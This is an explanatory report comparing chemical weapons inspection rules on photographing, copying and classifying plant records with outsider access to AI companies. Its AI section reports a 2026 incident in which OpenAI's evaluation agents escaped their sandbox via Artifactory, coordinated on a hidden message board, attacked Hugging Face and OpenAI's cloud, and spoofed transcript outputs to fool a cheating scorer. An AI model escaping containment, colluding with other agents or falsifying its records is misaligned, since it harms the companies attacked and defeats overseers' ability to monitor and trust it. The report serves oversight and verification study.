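Suppose a team is inspecting a Schedule 2 plant whose facility agreement has no photography clause. During the briefing, the manager said that reactor 4 had stood empty since January. In the control room, an inspector notices a screen showing reactor 4 at 80 degrees Celsius, with a batch number beside it. The screen also shows the catalyst settings for the company's best-selling product, which is in reactor 2. The team leader asks for a photograph of the screen, and the manager refuses because a competitor could use the settings to copy the process.

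The manager has a good reason to protect the settings for reactor 2 but not the line about reactor 4. The host has no safety objection because a camera could not ignite anything in the room. The request falls within the mandate because an undeclared batch could mean undeclared production. The manager might argue that the Confidentiality Annex lets the state take any measures it deems necessary to protect the company's secrets. The team leader can reply that this right depends on the state demonstrating compliance, which an outright refusal does not do.

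The display could change while they argue, so the team leader notes the time, the temperature and the batch number, and asks the escort to confirm them. The Confidentiality Annex allows her to record these details because they are relevant to the inspection, but she leaves out the catalyst settings.

She then suggests several ways to get a usable picture. An operator could open a page that shows only reactor 4. If the system has no such page, an inspector could look at the full screen, so as to vouch for what will be hidden, and an engineer could then tape card over the settings. Or the host could photograph the whole screen and keep the print locked up at the plant, which the Confidentiality Annex permits for sensitive material needed only for inspections of that site. A later team could consult the print, but officials in The Hague would not see it. Logging off the computer is also on the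 managed access list, but here it would remove the evidence along with the secret.

If the manager accepts the card, the photograph shows the reactor number, the temperature, the batch number and the time. The manager then explains that the staff are cleaning reactor 4 with hot solvent before restarting it, and that the system gives every cleaning job a batch number. The team checks this against the production log and the solvent stock. If both match, this resolves the ambiguity, and the report has a photograph that supports the explanation.

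If the manager instead rejects every version, the decision passes to the escort, who represents the state and knows that any query from The Hague will go to the government, not the company. If the escort supports the manager, the team leader puts her request in writing and notifies the Secretariat. The preliminary findings include the request, the alternatives she offered and the reason for the refusal.

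What happens next depends mostly on the other evidence. If the log and the solvent stock support the cleaning story, officials will probably ask the state for an explanation at most. If several pages of the log are also missing, the team cannot establish what was in reactor 4, and the refusal becomes part of an uncertainty that the Director-General has to raise with the state. By then the reactor is cold and the screen has changed, so the team can no longer take the photograph. The state could still send the control system's stored temperature readings for that day, but officials would have to judge how far to trust a file that the plant had weeks to prepare.

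## Which records can inspectors copy and take away?

Officials in The Hague could more easily trust a plant's stored temperature readings if inspectors took a copy away on the day of the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention clearly entitles inspectors to read such records but does not expressly entitle them to copy any. According to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, paragraph 47 of Part II lets them inspect the records they consider relevant but does not mention copies. Paragraph 60 requires the team to provide, with its preliminary findings, a list of the copies of written information and data it will take off-site. The drafters evidently expected inspectors to take some copies, but neither paragraph specifies who chooses them.

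The rules for photographs and samples are clearer. Each side keeps one copy of every photograph, and under paragraph 55 the team sends samples to outside laboratories if it thinks this necessary. A team leader who wants a copy of a production log could rely on paragraph 46, which requires the state to provide the information inspectors need. But paragraph 46 is about interviews, and an escort can reply that showing the log provides the information. The escort's reading fits the word "inspect" in paragraph 47, while the team leader's makes better sense of the list in paragraph 60. In practice, the two sides have to settle this in a facility agreement or at the plant.

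### Three classes of document

Under the OPCW's storage model, inspectors may take away records only if the state specifically authorises it, unless the records are attached to the preliminary findings. Since the inspectors write the findings, the team leader can at least propose attaching a record, though the model does not cover what happens if the escort objects.

For commercial plants, the OPCW's Schedule 2 model agreement leaves the two sides to settle which records inspectors can copy and take away. Its attachment on confidentiality has headings for the classification of papers, receipts, storage at the plant and the removal of material, with blank spaces for the agreed terms. Another attachment lists the records that the plant will routinely show, and a third lists anything from the opening briefing that inspectors may take away. If a government fills in these spaces carefully, inspectors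 and escorts can avoid most arguments during the inspection.

The American draft for Schedule 2 sites, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, is much more specific. It sorts every document given to the team, photographs included, into one of three classes:

| Class | What the inspectors may do | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May leave the site | Use it at the plant and take it away | It travels with the preliminary findings |
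| On-site use only | Use it at the plant during the inspection | The team returns it when the inspection ends |
| Supervised use only | Read it while an escort or a member of staff watches | The team returns it as soon as it has finished reading |

The state numbers each document and marks it with the class and the level of confidentiality that the state wants. The plant's representative signs a release before the inspectors see the document and, for the two restricted classes, signs a receipt when it comes back. The signatures protect both sides, because a team accused of taking a recipe can produce the receipt, and the plant can show what it handed over. Signing also takes time, which matters when the team has 96 hours and wants to see several hundred invoices.

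The draft is stricter than the OPCW's storage model. A record may leave only if the state has marked it for removal and the team has attached it to the findings. Everything else goes back to the host or into a box at the plant sealed by both sides (a "dual control container" in the OPCW's models).

All three classes cover information that the state "permits" the team to use. The draft has no class for records the state would rather not show, so paragraph 47, which prevails over a facility agreement, still governs those records. The classes therefore limit what inspectors may do with a record more than which records they may see.

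The draft is labelled as a supplement to Part 716 of the American regulations. That part was still in force in April 2026, but its current edition may no longer contain the draft. The three classes are good evidence of what American officials wanted when they drafted the text, but weaker evidence of how inspections at American plants run now.

### How the findings list each record

The preliminary findings include a table of the records the team reviewed. The UK National Authority reproduces the OPCW's template for plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals. The table in that template has columns for each record's name and date, the purpose of the review and any remarks. The remarks show whether the record has left the site or stayed in the jointly sealed container, and give its identification number and confidentiality level. Inspectors also use the template to list the items they reviewed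 and returned.

A completed table might look like this, with invented entries:

| Record | Date | Purpose | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production log, plant 2 | January to December 2025 | Check the declared output | Reviewed and returned |
| Company registration certificate | March 2019 | Confirm who owns the site | Taken off-site, item 1, OPCW Restricted |
| Batch sheets, reactor 6 | June 2025 | Explain a gap in the output figures | Jointly sealed container, item 2, OPCW Highly Protected |

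From this table, an official in The Hague can learn that the batch sheets exist, why the team wanted them and where they are, without seeing them. The next team can ask for item 2 by number. The host would struggle to deny that the sheets existed, because its own representative took notice of the findings in writing. The number doesn't record what a document contains, so only the seal on the container can show that nobody has swapped a page.

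### Copies for the host

Paragraph 50 gives the inspected State Party the right to receive, on request, copies of the information and data that the Technical Secretariat has gathered about its facilities. The state doesn't have to give a reason, and the paragraph sets no deadline for asking. The state can use the copies to check the team's figures, write comments for the final report, and work out what a leak from the Secretariat would reveal. The right belongs to the state, so a company that wants copies has to ask its own government.

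It is less clear whether the right extends to an inspector's handwritten notes. A meter reading in a notebook is surely data about the facility, but a reminder to ask about missing drums is harder to describe that way. The OPCW's Schedule 2 model avoids the problem by letting the two sides agree on a procedure for copying inspectors' notebooks, among other items.

A host has a fair reason to want copies of the inspectors' notebooks. An inspector may have written down a catalyst temperature that has no bearing on compliance, and the escort can have it struck out only if somebody notices it. But the notes also reveal which answers the inspectors doubt and which records they plan to check next, so a dishonest host that read them on the second evening of a four-day inspection would have the night to prepare. If the two sides agree to copy notebooks at all, it seems better to do so after the last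 records have come back, although the host would still learn something about how the next team is likely to work.

### Erased drives and inviolable papers

In Britain, once both sides have finished with the findings, the UK National Authority checks the inspection team's equipment to ensure that all hard drives are erased and that the team takes no information or documents off-site without the plant's full consent.

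This is in tension with the inspectors' privileges. Paragraph 11(c) makes their papers and correspondence, including records, as inviolable as a diplomat's, and lets inspectors communicate with the Secretariat in code. An escort therefore has no right to read an inspector's files. Paragraph 29 lets the state check equipment as it leaves the country, but only to confirm its identity, for example that a laptop is the one that came in. If a state believes that inspectors have abused their privileges, paragraph 13 requires consultations with the Director-General but does not provide for a search.

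The British practice is probably compatible with these rules as long as the inspectors agree to it. If they wipe the drives themselves and the escort confirms that nothing is left, nobody has read a protected paper. The British guide does not specify who wipes the drives. If a team leader refused, the escort would have little legal basis for keeping the laptop and would have to raise the matter with The Hague. The consent requirement makes most sense if it applies only to the company's own documents and copies of them. If it also covered the inspectors' notes, a plant manager could stop them from taking away papers that a treaty protects.

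Wiping a drive at the end of an inspection does not remove information that has already been sent from the site. The British guide asks plants to provide a fax line so that the team can send a situation report to The Hague at the end of each day. The OPCW's (2008) guidance on handling confidential documents asks governments not to send the organisation classified material by e-mail, post, courier or fax. Inspectors' daily reports presumably omit such material or are encrypted.

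The main benefit is protection against accidents. Over four days, an inspector might collect three years of invoices on a laptop and then leave it in a taxi. The OPCW also benefits, because nobody can steal data from it that it doesn't hold. The drawback is that the team's calculations can be lost. If an inspector did the mass balance in a spreadsheet and the team didn't attach it to the findings, a supervisor in The Hague who doubts the total cannot redo the calculation and has to ask the inspector how it was done.

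### Who decides how secret a copy is?

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, known as the Confidentiality Annex, governs what happens to a copy after it leaves the plant. It is part of the Convention and binds states and the OPCW as firmly as the main articles do, according to the commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The annex requires the OPCW to have a classification system with clear criteria and to apply it uniformly. The detailed rules are in the confidentiality policy, which the OPCW (1997) adopted in the first weeks after the treaty took effect and last revised in 2017.

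Information counts as confidential if the state that supplied it, and to which it refers, designates it so. It also counts if the Director-General judges that its unauthorised disclosure could damage that state or the working of the Convention. The level depends on how much harm disclosure could do, and how much advantage it could give to somebody else, such as a competitor. The OPCW's guidance sets out three levels:

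| Level | Likely effect of a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Prejudicial to the Convention, a state or a company | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| OPCW Protected | Possible substantial damage | Inspection reports, facility agreements, unpublished details of production processes |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Sample results, process flow diagrams, photographs and plans of the site, detailed customer lists |

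The state has the final say over the classification level of anything it provides. In Britain, the plant must also agree the classification of the preliminary findings, and the UK National Authority recommends using the same level as the plant's declaration. Companies and governments have good reason to choose a high level, because a leak would harm them, while the inconvenience of handling highly classified material falls mostly on the OPCW.

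However, a state cannot use a high confidentiality level to hide a breach. The *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, 1995) includes a draft of the policy that bars states from designating information as confidential to conceal non-compliance. The draft also bars them from blocking information that the Convention requires the OPCW to send to other members. The Preparatory Commission, which set up the OPCW before the Convention took effect, adopted the draft with amendments (OPCW, 2006).

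Classification slows the sharing of evidence. When members meet to discuss a confidential document, each state gets one copy, which an authorised representative has to collect, and the Secretariat's staff may not make more. A government that wants its own chemist to examine a disputed log would have to send the chemist that copy or bring the chemist to where it is held.

The guidance lists photographs at the highest level, among information that inspectors normally need only during the inspection. It allows such material to stay at the plant for inspectors to use there. The Secretariat then does not classify it, but inspectors must still protect it as carefully as Highly Protected material. Not every photograph can stay there, because the team keeps its own copy and must include pictures of unresolved objects in its report. The sensible reading is that a photograph may stay at the plant if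 both sides agree and it isn't needed for the report.

The rules also cover secrets that inspectors come across by chance. Paragraph 13 of the Annex, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets the state point out documents that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. If such material reaches The Hague despite the ban on recording it, whether by mistake or by agreement, the Secretariat must treat it as Highly Protected unless the state specifies otherwise.

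### If somebody leaks

Under the Confidentiality Annex, the Director-General must promptly open an investigation if there are sufficient signs of a breach or if a member state alleges one. A company that suspects a breach therefore needs its government to make the allegation. The Director-General disciplines any staff member responsible and, in a serious case, may also waive the person's immunity so that a national court can try them. Paragraph 14 of Part II requires the waiver to be express.

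The rules are weakest on compensation. Paragraph 22 of the Annex frees the OPCW from liability for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, and the OPCW's model agreements keep that exemption in their provisions on claims for damage. The experts who drafted the policy in 1995 discussed compensation but received no new proposals, and recommended further study. They also stressed that sanctions for serious breaches needed to be credible. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes unauthorised disclosure in the UK of information obtained under the Act a criminal offence, with narrow exceptions. Going by the British guide's description, the offence would not cover a leak in The Hague. Even if an inspector were dismissed, and perhaps prosecuted, the company could still have no claim against the OPCW.

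A breach that involves both a state and the OPCW goes to the Confidentiality Commission. For example, a document that both had held might leak, with each blaming the other. The member states appointed 20 people to the commission in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (1997). The latest version of those procedures is dated 30 November 2022, according to the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page.

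Numbered copies and signed releases would help investigators trace such a leak. If the plant's records show that item 7 never left the site, the leak probably came from the plant's side or from an inspector's memory. If item 7 went to The Hague, investigators can start with the people who handled it there.

### When the evidence stays at the plant

All these protections work best when little leaves the plant, but then the evidence stays with the inspected party. A second expert in The Hague cannot read the original record, and the host could lose or alter it.

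An inspector might read 32 tonnes for June in a batch log and write it down. If a different team finds three years later that the same log gives 23, the company can say the first inspector swapped the digits. That is possible, and the earlier findings cannot disprove it because they contain only what the inspector wrote down.

A copy of the page in the jointly sealed container would settle the question. If the sealed copy shows 32, somebody has changed the log. If it shows 23, the inspector made a mistake and the company is cleared, so an honest host also has a reason to want the container. Under the American draft, the inspection team, the state and the plant's representative may each decide to keep documents in it. The state buys the container on request, and the OPCW reimburses the state. The preliminary findings include the records of seals, so OPCW headquarters in The Hague can know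 which seal to expect even though it doesn't have the papers.

A seal cannot stop anyone from opening the container, but it makes it difficult to do so secretly. A host might still break the seal and blame a flood rather than let inspectors see a page that proves its declaration false. The broken seal would at least give the next team a reason to look harder at June.

The container also preserves records from years that an ordinary inspection may no longer cover. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors need the host's agreement to review records from before the usual three years. The UK National Authority reports that British plants of this type are inspected every three to four years on average. By the next inspection, the disputed year may fall outside the normal review period, and a copy in the container could be the easiest way to check that year's records.

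The weakness is that the Director-General receives the report within a month, while the container may stay shut for years. At Schedule 3 plants and producers of other organic chemicals, the UK National Authority cannot predict when inspectors will return, so the container may never be opened. If the Director-General asks the state to clear up an uncertainty, the state could agree to release a sealed record early, but the evidence would then again depend on the state's consent.

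This suggests that a team leader should press for copies of records that bear on an open question, because officials will judge that question within weeks. Those copies should leave with the findings, at the highest level of classification if necessary. Records that only support a figure both sides already accept can safely stay in the container.

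## What have outsiders been allowed to see and copy at AI companies?

Even without a treaty, outsiders have examined some AI companies' records by invitation, and European Union law now lets officials demand them. The important details of each arrangement are who produced and who chose the records, whether the outsiders could keep copies, whether the company could redact or block the results, and whether anyone recorded a refusal.

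### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, such as by running commands on a computer. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws, in closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied them with software packages.

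OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and a Redwood researcher. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside Artifactory, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

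All the main evidence came from OpenAI's own systems. The investigators worked with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so OpenAI's staff supplied the datasets they asked for. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

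OpenAI had a large say in what the investigation covered. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, lists what the agreement excluded, such as how well the safeguards worked and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. On a chemical inspection, by contrast, the Director-General writes the mandate.

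Because of the end date, the investigators received no transcripts of the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud.

### Testing whether the records were complete

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts that its staff had selected. The investigators kept asking for more, and the evidence grew over three visits:

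| Visit | What the investigators had | What was still missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 selected transcripts by the end, and 1.2 million entries from the message board | How OpenAI had built the datasets, and how much they left out |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with explanations of how OpenAI had chosen them | Most of the agent activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in all | A little under 10% of the activity on the message board |

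OpenAI had found the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. That search could easily have missed an agent that helped in some other way. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, close to one the investigators had proposed. It searched the test's transcripts for the part of Artifactory that held the message board, together with the letters "zz", which agents put at the start of their messages. A rule like this leaves a company less room to pick favourable records, and outsiders can judge whether it is sensible without seeing the files it excludes.

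METR checked whether the transcripts were complete, much as a chemical inspector does a mass balance. Any agent that posted to the message board should have a transcript showing it doing so, so the investigators drew 100 random messages and tried to trace each to its author. During the second visit, 15 of the 100 concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI later found six of the 15, then ran a larger test and estimated that the dataset held roughly 30% of the activity. It invited the investigators back to work on a fuller set.

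Using that set, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and identified a likely author for six more. This is strong evidence that OpenAI had not left out many transcripts by accident. It is weaker evidence against deliberate removal, because both records came from OpenAI, and a company that deleted both an agent's messages and its transcript would pass the test. The investigators saw no sign of redaction in the transcripts, and OpenAI attested that there was none.

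METR also reports a request that OpenAI did not meet at first. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but said they could go ahead without it if their report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to proceed without it because reconstructing the data would take substantial extra time. It later provided most of what the investigators asked for in a revised proposal. The published timeline includes all of this, which makes it more informative than a statement that the company cooperated.

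### Records that the agents could alter

At a chemical plant, staff might falsify a log, but at OpenAI the agents under investigation tried to do so themselves. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to change what the transcripts showed. In at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the total, they succeeded in a small way. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden process had replaced the command.

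The cases METR found were obvious tests. The investigators found no larger forgery and no successful change to earlier parts of a transcript, but they could not rule either out. Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had administrator rights on the computers that ran it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any way that mattered, partly because the agents had little reason to.

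Some earlier messages were not available. OpenAI says that switching to a new, empty copy of Artifactory on 6 July erased the messages on an earlier board. Its report also says that it preserved the compromised version's storage when it took that version offline the day before. If so, some of the old messages may still exist. The investigators saw one transcript from before the switch and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical step between 26 June and 6 July.

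The transcripts also did not give the time of each action, and OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the times with the hours and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it from the known times around it. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions as a further check, so the testing depended partly on the company.

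The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledges that the model made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could have lied without anyone noticing. An inspector who borrows the host's camera has a similar problem but can compare the photograph with the tank. Here, nobody could read enough of the transcripts to check all of the model's analysis.

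### What left OpenAI's offices

The investigators seem to have had little or no access to the transcripts away from OpenAI. At the end of the first visit, the company sent the investigators' unfinished draft and some supporting material to the investigators' own accounts, and they wrote from those. In one footnote, they are unsure which agent had given an order because they added the anecdote while off the premises. The transcripts were treated much like papers that chemical inspectors may use only on site, except that METR's report describes no sealed copy for a later team.

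OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked them with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures about its models and part of one agent's name. Outside readers can therefore check only some of the investigators' interpretations against the original words.

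In return, the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. They stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions. Chemical inspection reports could include a similar statement about covered objects.

METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also faced a subtler pressure, because OpenAI did not have to invite anyone. The investigators write that they worried about discouraging other companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. OPCW inspectors have less reason to worry about this, because a state that has joined the Convention cannot simply stop inviting them.

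OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It had hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see the report in advance, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims.

### What European officials can demand

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, gives officials powers that METR lacked. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a company to hand over the technical documentation the Act obliges the company to keep, and any additional information needed to judge whether the company is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it requires and set a deadline.

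The company still produces the records, but the Commission chooses which ones and receives a copy. Article 91 of the Act does not give the company a right to redact trade secrets before it sends the documents. The Act instead protects the secrets through Article 78, which requires officials to respect confidentiality, to ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

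Deletion protects companies against leaks, but it also removes evidence that a jointly sealed container would preserve. If the Commission deletes a training log after closing a case, and a whistleblower claims two years later that the company falsified the log, officials cannot compare the old copy with a new one. The Act has one rule that keeps documents at their source. When police, immigration or asylum authorities have themselves developed certain high-risk AI systems, the technical documentation stays on their premises. Supervisors with the right security clearance can consult it there or obtain a copy.

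Article 92 goes further and lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this, and can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The article does not specify whether the experts may keep what they see, and it leaves the detailed arrangements to further legislation by the Commission.

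Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or denying access to a model. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Act does not oblige the Commission to publish its requests, and the AI Office may begin with an informal dialogue, so a company could resist and then give way without outsiders finding out.

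Neither article lets officials enter a company's premises, and both depend on a link to the European market. That link matters for an incident like the one in July, because the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Commission might therefore struggle to demand that model's transcripts, although GPT-5.6 Sol was on public sale. The outside investigators had no legal powers, yet they read transcripts that a regulator might not have been able to obtain.

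The US Federal Trade Commission, which can compel companies to produce documents, has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Later that month six companies, including these two, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording leaves each company to decide what outsiders can see and copy, and what to redact.

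Arrangements for outside evaluators have varied. In one exercise, a METR researcher tested Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents (METR, 2026). The 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some METR staff received a redacted version. METR later published more detailed findings. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's evaluators had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in previous projects of this kind.

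Anthropic announced its new terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools, broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can presumably search for records themselves, whereas the investigators at OpenAI had to describe what they wanted and wait for an extract. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

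The access is not the same for every evaluator. Anthropic has three levels, and OpenAI has separate terms for each of its assessors:

| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of an employee | METR decides, but Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information |
| Evaluators at Anthropic's middle level | More than for a narrow review | The evaluator decides |
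| SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, at Anthropic | Enough for a narrow review | Anthropic must give permission |
| Apollo Research, an AI safety group, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Apollo writes the reports, but OpenAI may request redactions |

Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms are stronger than those of the July investigation, under which OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

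The press reports do not mention whether METR can take copies away. Since Anthropic supplies the computers, the records probably stay on its systems. Employers can usually log activity on work computers, so Anthropic might be able to tell which files the evaluators open and in what order, much as the host of a chemical weapons inspection could from copies of inspectors' notebooks. METR could reveal less by keeping its notes elsewhere, if the agreement allows that.

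OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

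Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This warns readers, as a recorded refusal does in a chemical inspection report, but a company could still keep a damaging remark out of the report by declining to confirm it.

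METR's assessment at OpenAI will cover the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will choose its own priorities within that run and can sample versions of the model, its recorded behaviour and the monitoring records. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. He considers Goodfire's part close to contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. On the published terms he seems right about access, because an assessor who can search only one training run would not see a problem in another.

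Financial ties also complicate the evaluators' independence. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate. But Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the work of its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not yet settled.

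### Proposals for international verification

Every case so far involves a company and either an invited guest or a regulator. An international agreement would also have to satisfy governments that distrust each other. Researchers have published proposals for checking compliance with such an agreement, and most focus on chips because training the largest models takes thousands of them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp, Oliver Marks and colleagues, 2025) sets out six approaches to verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The approaches deliberately overlap, so that a state that defeats one still has to get past the others. The paper cautions that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been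 seriously tested.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. The treaty would limit the computation in a training run and have states track chips and verify how their owners use them. It also borrows challenge inspections from arms control.

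Both works explain at length what an inspectorate would need to find out. Their summaries do not cover what happens to the evidence afterward, such as who copies a log, who holds the copy between inspections, and what an inspector may take home. The Convention's drafters put the rule on copies of photographs in the Verification Annex itself rather than leaving it for later negotiation.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it produced that snapshot. Inspectors would then check the proof on computers that both sides trust, so the developer would not have to give its model to a rival state. The plan resembles the jointly sealed container, but both sides would have to trust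 a working computer rather than a locked box. It is only a design, and no state has adopted it.

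## What does a file hash prove, and what does it leave open?

Several proposals for checking AI agreements would leave the files with the host and give inspectors only a hash of each one. A hash is a short value of fixed length calculated from a file. Anyone who applies the same published method to the same file gets the same hash, but changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash. An inspector who recorded a file's hash in March can ask for the file in October, hash it again and see whether it has changed.

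The *Secure Hash Standard* (2015), from the US standards institute NIST, defines a common method called SHA-256. The computer mixes the file, in blocks of 64 bytes, into a running value, and the final value is the hash. The hash is always 256 bits (32 bytes) long, whether the file contains a single word or two terabytes of data, which could hold a large AI model. People usually write it as 64 digits and letters. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

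Some different files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than 256-bit values. A host that found such a pair could give the inspectors the shared hash and later produce whichever file suited it. Finding a pair by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, by the formula in Philippe, Glaser and Felten's *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), a proposal for declaring nuclear weapons sites. At a billion billion attempts a second, that would take about 11 trillion years. Nobody has published a practical shortcut for SHA-256.

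A hash lets both sides check a file that only the host holds, whereas checking photographs against each other requires each side to keep a print. The inspectors therefore have no copy of the file to leak. The hash also protects the host, because an inspector who later misquoted a log could not produce a file to match the hash. But the inspectors depend on the host to keep the file, because a deleted file cannot be rebuilt from its hash, while a print is still evidence if the other side destroys its copy.

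A hash also doesn't show how much two files differ. People comparing photographic prints can ignore a slight difference in the light, but opening and resaving a spreadsheet may change its hash even if every figure stays the same. A mismatch therefore shows that two files are not identical, but not that anybody cheated.

Two files that differ at all will almost certainly have different hashes, which matters most if inspectors want to repeat a calculation and compare the hash of the result. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list six reasons why the same AI model can give different outputs for the same input. One is that the order of the arithmetic can change the answer. On a chip that caps every sum at 127, adding 50 to 127 and then subtracting 50 gives 77, but cancelling the two 50s first gives 127. They think developers can remove all six obstacles, for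 example by recording the random numbers the model used and calculating in whole numbers. A company that has not done this could fail the test even if it is honest.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash does not show that a file's contents are true. Suppose a data centre's schedule lists 6,000 chips as answering chatbot users when they were training an undeclared model. The false schedule would still match its hash. To test the schedule, inspectors need evidence that the host would find hard to make consistent with it, such as electricity readings for the same hours.

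A match also doesn't show that the file was the one in use. The host could keep an approved model on a disk, hash it in front of the inspectors, and run a different model on the chips. The chip snapshots that Shavit proposed could help detect this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that each chip could store a short hash of its part of the model instead of a full copy, ideally with its own digital signature. Inspectors could then compare that hash with the hash of the same part of the declared file. The paper rates this as moderately feasible, within one to five years. It would work only if the chip recorded its memory accurately, and the host could still run something else between snapshots.

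A verifier can also connect a file with the work that produced it by repeating some of that work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a method in which the developer keeps snapshots and records which data it used at each stage. The verifier then repeats a stretch of the training to check whether it leads from one snapshot to the next. Hashes can commit the developer to its snapshots in advance, but the verifier has to allow for small differences when comparing results unless the calculation repeats exactly.

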